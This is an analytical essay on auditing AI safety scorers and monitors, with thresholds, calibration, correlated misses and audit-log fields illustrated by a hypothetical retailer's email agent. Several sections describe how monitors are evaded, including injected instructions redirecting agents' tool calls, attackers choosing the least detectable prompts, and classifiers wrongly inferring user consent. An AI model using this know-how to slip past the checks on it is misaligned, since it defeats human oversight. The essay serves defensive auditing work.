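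A model could learn to write good plans and ignore them, so the training bases the reward on the plan and the answer together. A safe answer after a correct plan earns 2 points, a safe answer after a wrong plan loses 0.5, and an unsafe answer after a correct plan loses 2. On a model with 3 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time after this training, compared with 24.0% when the training rewarded the plan and answer separately. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.0% to 2.0%. With training on answers alone, attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time and the model refused 15.6% of harmless requests, so the plan seems to have improved the model's behaviour as well as the log.

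The plan may not show what drove the answer. The threat label was right 72% of the time, and the answer matched the announced action in 80% of cases. An auditor who relied on the plans would be misled about the model's action up to one time in five. Even a match is weak evidence that the plan drove the answer, because the same features of the request could have produced both. Jampani and colleagues do not claim that the plan is faithful to the model's internal workings. A more direct test would be to edit the plan before the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

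The paper also suggests a wrapper that substitutes a standard refusal whenever the model plans to refuse but its answer does something else. With that wrapper, a plan to refuse controls the outcome. But if someone convinces the model that a harmful request is benign, its plan will treat the request as benign, and its harmful answer will be consistent with that plan. The log would show no conflict. A separate scorer is supposed to catch this failure.

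REALGUARD is separate from the model that answers, and it leaves the explanation of its verdicts to another model. Earlier guard models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, which made them slow. REALGUARD instead feeds its internal state back into itself up to six times, without producing words, and then labels the request and the response. If someone later asks for an explanation, a second, smaller model writes one from the conversation and the guard's internal states. The largest version took 57 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 792 for the guard model Liu and colleagues built it on. The largest version's average F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was also slightly higher (84.9 against 84.0 out of 100). An explanation takes a further 245 milliseconds.

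An evaluator model rated 87.7% of the explanations acceptable, and people who checked 386 of them agreed with its ratings 94.8% of the time. But Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the explainer that had no access to the guard's internal states, and 83.75% of its explanations were acceptable. An explanation can therefore satisfy a reviewer without any information about how the guard reached its verdict. In one published failure, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and the assistant replies that it is not. The guard wrongly passed the reply as harmless, and the explainer fluently justified the verdict by calling the reply factual information.

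Such an explanation could help the retailer's auditor find the part of an email worth examining, but it is not evidence of why the email got its score. The score and the exact version of the scorer are better evidence, because the auditor can run the email through that version again.

### Anthropic's deployed scorer

The classifier in Claude Code is a useful case because Anthropic has published error rates for it, including some from real use. It has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to flag an action and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

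| Stage | False alarms, real tool calls (10,000) | Misses, real excessive actions (52) | Misses, constructed data thefts (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The deployed system catches 83% of the real cases and 94.3% of the constructed ones. The 17% miss rate on real cases is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from Anthropic's own staff, and only from cases where someone denied the action or noticed it afterwards. The system's second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. At the retailer's volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean about 4,000 false alarms a day.

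In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not consented to having the project's history overwritten. This fits the finding, from outside Anthropic, that stating the scope of authorisation helps.

Anthropic later compared the classifier with 1,053 people hired for a coding study, replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Apollo Research, an outside safety company, also attacked the classifier for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, in tests that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. That is better evidence than a company's own retest, though Anthropic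 published the result itself.

### Shared blind spots

A company might try to make up for one scorer's misses by adding another. Critics object that scorers built from similar models miss the same cases. Suppose the retailer adds a second scorer, and each misses 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests. If their misses are independent, only one request gets past both. In general, if each scorer misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

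*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.44, about five requests get past both. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would report one.

Correlations of this size may be realistic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families were together worth only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for the effective number of votes from *n* judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), this corresponds to a correlation *ρ* of about 0.44. Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence.

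Agreement between scorers can hide errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that when models make the same mistake consistently, their answers contain no contradiction for a checker to find. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

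Different kinds of scorer can also fail on the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that if some cases are harder than others, even independently built programs will tend to fail on the same ones. In Anthropic's study, for example, human testers were the second check. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), although they refused 13.6% overall. Both missed 110 commands, when about 100 would be expected if their failures were independent.

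A second scorer can still be worth having when its errors are correlated with the first's. In the retailer's case, it cuts the misses from ten to five. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also cites Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge on several benchmarks. A safety pipeline can also hold an email if any scorer flags it, instead of taking a vote. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Holding every flagged email causes more false alarms, since two scorers that each flag 1% of harmless emails could together flag almost 2%.

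I find the reply convincing as a reason to add scorers, but it does not rescue the multiplied figure.

 An auditor should ask how many known harmful cases got past all the scorers together.

### Validating a scorer without agreed labels

That count requires cases whose correct label people agree on, and often no such cases exist. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models without a labelled safety test in Norwegian for its field. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses one model to question the candidate and another to judge the conversation on a five-step severity scale. They require the tool to pass three checks instead of measuring its agreement with labels.

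1. It must respond to a known difference. They compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reliable judges, the chance that an ordinary model's run scored above an altered copy's was at least 89% for every model size.
2. The scores must depend mainly on the candidate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the candidate's influence on the variation in scores was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questioning model and 0.25 for the judge.
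3. The scores must be stable. A single run of an ordinary model differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and an average of nine runs by 0.9, though nine runs naturally resemble the ten from which they come.

Severity ratings depend on the judge. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Two larger local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged them again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, so they can't reveal mistakes that a judge shares with GPT-5.

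Passing the checks supports only the narrow claim that one model scored better than another with the same scenarios, scoring guide, questioner and judge. Gautam and colleagues rule out claims of legal compliance, complete coverage of hazards or fitness for deployment. Which model does better can also depend on the measure. The largest Borealis model had fewer critical failures overall than the Gemma model of the same size (15.3% against 22.8%), but more in the scenarios about language.

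The retailer could use this method to show that a new agent behaves better than the old one on a fixed set of scenarios, but not that 0.86 was the right score for the email about the father's account or that its scorer catches 90% of harmful emails. The first check, however, also works for a runtime scorer and doesn't require a benchmark. If the scorer gives an email to a stranger's address the same score as an identical email to the address on file, it has missed a difference that matters.

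### The case for safety inside the model

A scorer has less to catch if the model rarely attempts anything harmful, and some evidence suggests that the model's own behaviour matters more than the scorer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in 72 scenarios with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer. The reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, but attacks still succeeded far less often against the Claude models, which had no reviewer.

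Anthropic paid for the test and published it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before publication, so the gap between the companies may have changed. But the result shows that outsiders can measure safety that comes from training, by attacking the model and counting the successful attacks, even if they cannot trace an individual refusal to a rule.

Jampani and colleagues argue for putting the safety decision inside the model but still recommend external scorers as a further layer. The Trajectory Labs test is useful to an auditor because it ran the same attacks with the scorer on and off. Without both results, a company could credit its scorer with protection that came from the model, and would discover the mistake only after replacing the model.

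## Explicit thresholds: turning a score into a rule

The third premise is that an explicit threshold, such as the retailer's 0.80, turns the scorer's judgement into a rule that an outsider can check. This is clearly right for a single email, since anyone who knows the score, the threshold and the outcome can see whether the retailer followed its rule. But the retailer could follow a bad rule perfectly, or keep the threshold at 0.80 while the meaning of that score changed. An auditor therefore also has to ask why the retailer chose 0.80 and whether the scorer has changed since.

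### Missed harm against false alarms

The pipeline acts when the score is at or above a threshold *t*. Suppose the retailer tries three values of *t* on one day's million requests, 100 of them harmful. The results below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests held (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 9,999 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 1,000 |

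Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, and only a better scorer would reduce both.

Some products let the operator set the sensitivity threshold. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a guardrail platform, the guard model's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the software compares the probability of "unsafe" with the operator's threshold. Researchers who compare guard models often use a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does so because tuning the threshold requires the real ratio of harmful to harmless cases, which is often unknown.

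However, models with the same default cut-off can apply very different standards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave general-purpose language models the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful, and asked whether to flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A company that replaced one model with the other without changing the cut-off would reverse its policy on which kind of error to tolerate.

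### Calibration and the cost of each error

Scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of harm, so that about 30% of emails scoring 0.30 are harmful. OpenAI promised calibrated scores in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, meaning their confidence exceeded their accuracy. A model can also be well calibrated on average and still be poor at catching harm. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but also the highest miss rate.

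If a score is a calibrated probability, a company can derive its threshold from the costs of the two errors. The standard source is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let *p* be the probability that an email is harmful, *C*_block the cost of wrongly holding a harmless email, and *C*_miss the cost of releasing a harmful one. Holding the email has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_block, and releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Holding is at least as good when

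*p* × *C*_miss ≥ (1 − *p*) × *C*_block,

which rearranges to *p* ≥ *t*, where

*t* = *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss).

If a leak is 99 times as bad as a wrong hold, the threshold is 0.01. The retailer should then hold an email that is 98% likely to be harmless.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one error is assumed to be relative to the other. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. The retailer's 0.80 implies that holding a harmless email is four times as bad as leaking somebody's address, a weighting no privacy officer would approve.

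The retailer may have a defence, because calibration depends on the mix of cases. Suppose its scorer was accurate on a set in which half the emails were harmful, but only one in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, provided that harmful emails look the same in both settings and so do harmless ones. Here, the conversion divides the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 9,999. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.04%. If so, the retailer's threshold implies that a leak is about 2,500 times as costly as a wrong hold. The threshold of 0.01 for real traffic corresponds to about 0.99 on the scorer's scale.

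The same 0.80 threshold can therefore be reckless or very cautious, depending on the data behind the score. Without that information, an auditor can check whether the retailer applied the threshold but not whether it was a reasonable one.

The costs need checking too. Elkan points to a widely used set of German credit data whose published costs were inconsistent because some outcomes were measured against different baselines. Costs can also vary from case to case. In one of his examples, refusing a legitimate card payment costs a bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $20 payment only at about 34%. By the same reasoning, the retailer might want a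 lower threshold for home addresses than for order numbers. It also has an incentive to underestimate *C*_miss, because it pays the reviewers while its customers bear much of the harm from a leak.

### Rare harm and scarce reviewers

Suppose the retailer had a better scorer, with a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On a normal day it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

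This does not show that the threshold is wrong. If a leak is 99 times as bad as a wrong hold, preventing 95 leaks justifies up to 9,405 wrong holds, and the retailer has only 5,000. The difficulty is in reviewing the flags. At two minutes per email, the work would take about 21 people, each reviewing some 240 emails a day, of which perhaps four or five would be harmful. Reviewers who are nearly always right to click "release" may stop reading. If they were only as careful as the hired testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop just 13 of the 95 leaks, though those testers were busy with coding tasks.

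If the retailer has only five reviewers, they can check about 1,200 emails a day, and the retailer has to use the score to choose which ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study the same problem using math answers instead of emails. Three open models solved problems from two public test sets, GSM8K and MATH, and then judged their own answers. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for choosing which 5% of answers to review. One was the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct". The other came from a probe trained on the model's internal activity while it was judging.

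The probe found more of the errors in all six combinations of model and test set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. What the user experiences is the error rate among answers that nobody reviewed, which follows from a simple identity:

unreviewed error rate = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share reviewed).

Gemma 3 got 6.1% of its GSM8K answers wrong. The model's own verdict caught 26.3% of these errors, leaving 4.7% of the unreviewed answers wrong. The probe caught 48.7% of the errors, leaving 3.3% of the unreviewed answers wrong.

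Companies often report a scorer's quality as AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC reflects the average share of errors caught across all possible review rates, from checking no answers to checking all of them. Two scorers with similar AUROCs can therefore catch different shares of errors at the low review rate a company with five reviewers can manage. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the AUROCs were too close to separate (0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the verdict), yet when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the verdict 30.8%.

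A low catch rate can also result from a small review budget. For Llama 3.1 on MATH, 49.4% of answers were wrong, so a reviewer who checks 5% of the answers can find at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe caught 10.1%, which means almost every answer it selected was wrong. An auditor should ask about the review budget before attributing a low catch rate to the scorer.

The study covers small models and mathematics, and it does not include attackers. Its method also changes the kind of rule that the auditor must check. If reviewers always take the 1,200 riskiest emails, the cut-off depends on the day's traffic, and an email that the retailer holds on a quiet Monday may go out on a busy Friday. To check the decision on one email, the auditor would need the scores of all the other emails from that day.

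### Deriving a threshold from a target

A company may find it easier to state a tolerable miss rate than the cost of a leak. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for turning such a target into a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to safety monitors. The company collects *n* harmful examples, scores them, and finds the share that each possible threshold would miss. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

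(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × observed miss rate + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ target.

Suppose the retailer has 999 harmful emails and a target of 1%. If the threshold misses *k* of them, the left side is (*k* + 1)/1,000, so *k* can be at most 9. The retailer sorts the 999 emails by score and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest, leaving nine below it.

The extra 1 accounts for the next harmful email, which the retailer has not seen. If that email resembles the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ordering. The pipeline misses it only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, which has a 1% chance of happening. The formula also sets a minimum sample size. With 99 examples, the threshold must catch all of them to meet a 1% target. With fewer, the pipeline can meet the target only by holding every email.

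This procedure is attractive to an auditor because it replaces somebody's intuition about a threshold of 0.80 with a labelled set, a target and a calculation that an outsider can repeat. It works with any scorer, calibrated or not, because only the order of the scores matters.

However, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so a single threshold's miss rate can exceed the target without violating the guarantee. If the retailer's 999 emails are independent draws, there is about a 46% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the true rate within the target for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the retailer could allow about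 four misses among the 999 instead of nine.

A guarantee about misses also does not limit false alarms. If ten of the harmful emails look ordinary, the threshold that catches the tenth will also hold many ordinary emails. Calculating the threshold correctly does not make a poor scorer better at telling harmful emails from ordinary ones. Schirmer and colleagues found the same limit when they fixed the false alarm rate instead. Their monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one set of conversations, using a scorer trained for the task, but always less than 80% on another, using the general-purpose scorer Llama Guard.

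### When the traffic changes

The argument about the 1,000 places depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model must stay fixed. Both conditions may not hold in a deployed system, because customers start asking about new products, fraudsters learn which messages get through, and engineers update the scorer.

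*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) measured the effect of drift. When the test data came later in sequence than the calibration data, a fixed threshold failed to meet its target in 15 of 25 configurations, while a threshold that kept adjusting failed in one. But when the researchers calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 runs. Adjustment also needs feedback about errors, and the retailer doesn't learn of most of its misses.

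An adversary makes this problem worse. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports that conformal risk control exceeded a 5% error target in all ten runs on an adversarial stream of mathematics problems. The average error was only 5.4% on that stream, but 14.6% on another shifting stream.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) comes closest to the retailer's case. It studies agents whose tool calls an attacker tries to redirect, for example by changing the recipient of an email. The researchers replayed recorded attacks on six models. Their scorers relied heavily on spotting the attacker's text copied word for word. When the researchers removed that clue, a threshold set beforehand allowed violations in 4.8% of recipient and account fields on average, and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the scorer was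 now nearly useless, and the pipeline met its target by blocking or changing 84% of the harmless fields.

Some thresholds remain reliable despite drift. Rahman and colleagues also set separate thresholds for different kinds of field, and these stayed within the limit in all eight transfers to new models and attacks without recalibration. But the retailer cannot know in advance which kind of change it will face, which makes the auditor's job harder. A calibration certificate from March is good evidence about March's traffic, but the retailer needs fresh labelled examples to have equally good evidence about June's.

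### What an auditor needs besides the number

Because a bare 0.80 is so hard to interpret, a threshold needs its own file. These are the entries the retailer might keep.

| Entry | The retailer's version | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | A leak costs about 2,500 times as much as a wrong hold | Whether the number follows from the reason |
| Version | Threshold 7, for scorer 3.2, calibrated on March's emails | Whether the threshold and the scorer belong together |
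| Named owner | The head of data protection | Who answers for it, and whether that person also answers for reply times |
| Change history | Raised from 0.75 on 4 March after a retest | Which threshold applied when a given email went out |
| Rule for exceptions | A reviewer may release a held email and must state why | Whether a release was an exception or a breach |

The file requires few resources compared with the scorer. Three cases show that it matters most when all the retailer's decisions comply with the current rule.

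In the last week of November, the review queue reaches 12 hours, and an operations manager raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. The email about the father's account scores 0.86 and goes out. Its decision record shows a release with a score below the threshold, so an auditor who checks the record finds no breach. The auditor would need the change history to see that the retailer relaxed its rule when it was busiest, which is also when a fraudster would choose to write.

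The retailer may have good reasons to act under load, since thousands of customers are waiting for harmless replies. It should decide beforehand which compromises to make. It could let held emails wait longer, or send a short reply without personal data. If it does allow a higher threshold, the rule for exceptions should set a maximum, name who can approve the change and restore the old value automatically. Otherwise the emergency setting is likely to still be in place in January.

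Recalibrating a scorer can change which emails a fixed threshold holds. Suppose the retailer's supplier finds that its scorer is overconfident and corrects it by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. In Hu's tests, this correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no decisions, because those decisions used a cut-off of 0.5, the one score that temperature scaling leaves unchanged. The retailer's threshold is 0.80. With a constant of 2, the score of the email about the father's account falls from 0.86 to 0.71, so the email is no longer held. The retailer would have to lower the threshold to 0.67 to keep holding the same emails.

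Suppliers do change their scorers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". This qualifies the 2024 announcement's promise that scores would be much more consistent from one model to the next. The guide's sample code requests the scorer under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and a customer who logs only that name has no record of when the model behind it changed. Gulati and Wunder call for revalidation after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. They moved their probe from one test set to the other, with different numerical precision and answer lengths. It ranked answers less well in all six cases and did worse than the model's own verdict in five.

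The practical remedy is to version the scorer and the threshold together under one number. Before a new scorer goes live, the retailer can run it on the old labelled emails and count the decisions that change.

A single overall limit can hide failures in fields that are rare but dangerous. Rahman and colleagues found that recipients, accounts and similar fields made up about 12% of the fields in their agents' tool calls. If a company limits violations to 1% of all fields and every violation falls in that 12%, about 8% of those fields can violate the rule. On one public test, a pipeline reported an overall violation rate of 2.9%, well within its 10% limit, but let through every recipient or account field that the attacker had changed.

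Separate thresholds for each kind of field solve this problem but create others. In the main comparison, Rahman and colleagues' version stopped every attack, but it blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. When the pipeline rejected flagged calls, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% with no defence. Some fields were also too rare to calibrate separately. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, which is too few to support a limit below 1 in 23. Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the group and not credentials alone.

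Thresholds applied in sequence also affect one another. If an earlier filter decides which emails reach the retailer's scorer, adjusting that filter changes the mix of emails the scorer receives, and the calibration of the 0.80 threshold no longer applies. Stricter settings can also increase harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would triple the review queue, and hurried reviewers might release more harmful emails than the lower threshold had caught. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes this assumption by showing that the guarantee depends on a form of stability, which other procedures may also have. It would be simpler for the retailer to retest the whole pipeline, including the reviewers, whenever any threshold changes.

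### Whether to publish thresholds

Customers could hold the retailer to its rule more easily if they knew the threshold. The usual objection is that attackers would know it too and would write emails that score just below it, at 0.79.

How much knowing a threshold helps an attacker depends on its units. Anyone who knows the €5,000 limit on Koch's purchasing agent can split a purchase of €9,800 into two orders of €4,900. A risk-score threshold of 0.80 is less useful, because an attacker without access to the scorer can't tell what a draft would score. An attacker who has access hardly needs the threshold, because comparing scores is enough to find the prompts least likely to be caught. Rahman and colleagues simulated an attacker who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts, which pushed violations to between 3.6% and 6.5% under one fixed threshold with a limit of 2%. The danger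 is greatest when a company publishes its threshold and uses a scorer that anyone can download, since an attacker can then test drafts privately before submitting one.

Secrecy also gives limited protection, because a patient attacker can send many variations and see which ones get through, and it hinders honest outsiders. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm and a flag. In the example in OpenAI's guide, a violence score of 0.86 raises the flag, while a graphic-violence score of 0.38 does not. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, complains that the company doesn't provide the cut-offs that determine when a score raises a flag. A forum post is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy, but the guide doesn't list the cut-offs either. A customer who relies on the flag is therefore enforcing a rule that neither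 they nor their auditor can state.

The retailer can reasonably publish the kinds of email it holds, its target miss rate and the dates it changed the threshold, but show the exact threshold only to its auditor. If a limit is set in euros or number of messages, the retailer should assume that attackers know it and should apply it to running totals.

### Exact cut-offs and human discretion

An exact threshold treats emails that score 0.79 and 0.80 differently, although no scorer is precise enough to justify that. The reviewer stopped the email about the father's account because the address was unfamiliar, and a score can't represent that kind of reason. OpenAI's guide advises developers to use scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

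However, if staff had full discretion over which emails to hold, the auditor would have no rule to check their decisions against, and two customers with identical emails might be treated differently. The two approaches work well together if the threshold determines which emails a person must review and that person decides what happens to them. The retailer could also block emails scoring above 0.95 outright and send those between 0.80 and 0.95 to review. Hu found that passing the least confident decisions to people lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, but the size of the reduction depended on whether the model was less confident when it was wrong.

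The retailer still has to show that its reviewers exercise judgement. The share of held emails they release is a poor measure of this. When fewer than 2% of flags are right, a careful reviewer releases about 98% of the emails, and a reviewer who never reads them releases 100%. The rule for exceptions therefore requires a written reason, which an auditor can compare with the email to see whether the reviewer noticed the address.

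## What an audit log must contain

A reviewer's written reason for releasing an email helps an auditor only if the retailer keeps it with the rest of the record of that decision. The fourth premise is that a log of such decisions lets an outsider determine whether the operator followed its own rules. This depends mostly on which fields each entry contains, and much less on the number of entries.

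### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive the evidence an auditor needs from the verdict the auditor should be able to reach. A verdict covers the action, the context in which the system took it, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how far the auditor can trust the record. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

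| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields recoverable for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record; total amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | Share of policies decidable from the record; time from violation to finding |
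| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to signed entries; time and computing needed to verify it |

A log can include every event and still lack the detail an auditor needs to reconstruct them. For example, if a retailer logs every database query its AI agent makes but not which customer's record the agent asked for, an auditor can't reconstruct any of the queries.

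Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one the system failed to record. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

Responsibility often passes from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service. If the retailer's agent hands a task to a second agent, which uses another company's tool to look up an address, a log that lists only the second agent doesn't show where the task began.

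Under this framework, a system is auditable only with respect to a particular set of policies and minimum standards for seven of the ten measures, so a company's claim that its agent is auditable means little unless the company lists both. Several of the measures are shares of all events, including any that weren't logged, so the log alone isn't enough to calculate them. For example, to calculate what share of emails the retailer logged, an auditor needs a separate count of all the emails, perhaps from the mail server.

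### A missing field makes a rule undecidable

Policy checkability applies to rules that software can check against a record, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. For a rule that software cannot check this way, such as "Emails must not mislead customers", the log can only supply the text for a person to judge.

A structural rule simpler than the retailer's threshold would require approval before any email with customer data goes out. Here are three possible logs of an email sent at 14:06.

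| Field | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains customer data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved by | Reviewer 7 | None | No such field |
| Approved at | 14:05 | None | No such field |
| Sent at | 14:06 | 14:06 | 14:06 |
| Auditor's finding | Complied | Violated | Undecidable |

Log B proves a breach because the software looked for an approval and recorded "none". Log C has no approval field, so the auditor can't tell whether the email was reviewed. This difference is easy to lose in practice. If the retailer's software also writes "none" whenever it can't reach the review system, the auditor can't tell from log B either.

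Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires, and *S* the set of steps whose recorded fields could help decide whether the policy was followed, here including both the review and the sending of the email. If some field in *F* is missing from every step in *S*, the policy is undecidable from that log. They say the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from calling the field required. But it means that more logging helps only if it adds the missing field. Without that field, the retailer could log 50 details about each of 600,000 emails a day and still be unable to show that any email with customer data complied.

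The approval can be in a separate log, such as the review tool's, as long as the auditor has both logs and can match their entries. If the log shows that an email contained no customer data, the rule does not apply, so the auditor can clear that email without knowing whether anyone approved it.

Checking that an agent's email was approved before it was sent requires more than one extra log field. The auditor needs the times of approval and sending, taken from clocks that agree. If the clocks differ by five seconds and the recorded times are two seconds apart, the auditor can't tell which event came first. The log also has to show that the text sent was the text approved, since otherwise the agent could rewrite the email undetected after the review.

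An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the list of rules with the list of log fields, which requires no customer data and can be done before anything goes wrong. If five of the retailer's 20 structural rules depend on approval and the log has no approval field, the auditor can fully check at most 75% of the rules. The retailer should make the same comparison whenever it writes a new rule, because it can't go back and record approvals it missed.

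Researchers have had some success reconstructing other kinds of missing evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor with the key can identify which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models produce. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy was 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at most for other methods. The method might show which agent wrote a leaked email, but it can't show whether anyone approved the email.

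### A full decision record

The retailer's record for the email about the father's account could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Email draft 5127, from request 88304 |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:31:07 UTC |
| Proposed action | Send an email to an address not on file |
| Agent and requester | Customer-service agent, version 14, for a writer who had not proved her identity |
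| Data involved | Home address and recent orders |
| Evidence | Draft text and customer record, each in a separate store under a reference number |
| Rule | Hold any email with personal data that scores at or above the threshold |
| Scorer | Version 3.2 |
| Score | 0.86 |
| Threshold | 0.80 (version 7) |
| Decision | Hold |
| Enforcement | Email tool blocked at 10:31:07 |
| Review | Reviewer 7 rejected the draft at 10:40:52 because the address was unfamiliar |
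| Outcome | Not sent |

An auditor can use this record to repeat the automatic part of the decision. The auditor retrieves the draft, runs it through version 3.2 of the scorer, confirms that the result is 0.86, and checks in the change history that version 7 of the threshold applied on 12 May. Without the rule in the record, the auditor would have to guess it from the outcome, and almost any outcome is consistent with some rule. Decision and enforcement need separate rows because a log can contain a denial for a call that ran, as Shaw's study of Oathpost showed.

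Existing software can produce much of this record. For each tool call, the Aegis firewall stores the tool's name, full arguments and output, the time, and the policy decision. It records a pending call and its approval as separate states. Nian and colleagues rate it as fully supporting every dimension except responsibility. It falls short there because it identifies the immediate caller and the session but not the whole chain. They are assessing their own group's product, but the list of stored fields is specific enough for a customer to check.

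### Why the log must include what the controls let through

The log must include the emails that were sent, because when a rule tells the pipeline to hold certain emails, every violation is an email that went out. A retailer might prefer to log only the emails it blocks, which are few and seem to be the interesting ones, but that log would show no violations however often the retailer broke the rule.

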